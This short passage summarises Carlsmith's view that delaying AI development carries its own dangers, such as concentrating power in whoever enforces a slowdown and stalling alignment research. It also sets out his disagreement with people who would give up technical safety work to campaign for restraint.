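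Delay also has dangers. Carlsmith worries most that an international slowdown would concentrate power in whoever enforced it, or give authoritarian governments an advantage. He also points out that shutting down nearly all AI development could prevent the alignment research that the delay was supposed to allow. He still wants people to build the ability to slow down in case they need it, but he disagrees with those who would largely give up technical safety work to campaign for restraint.
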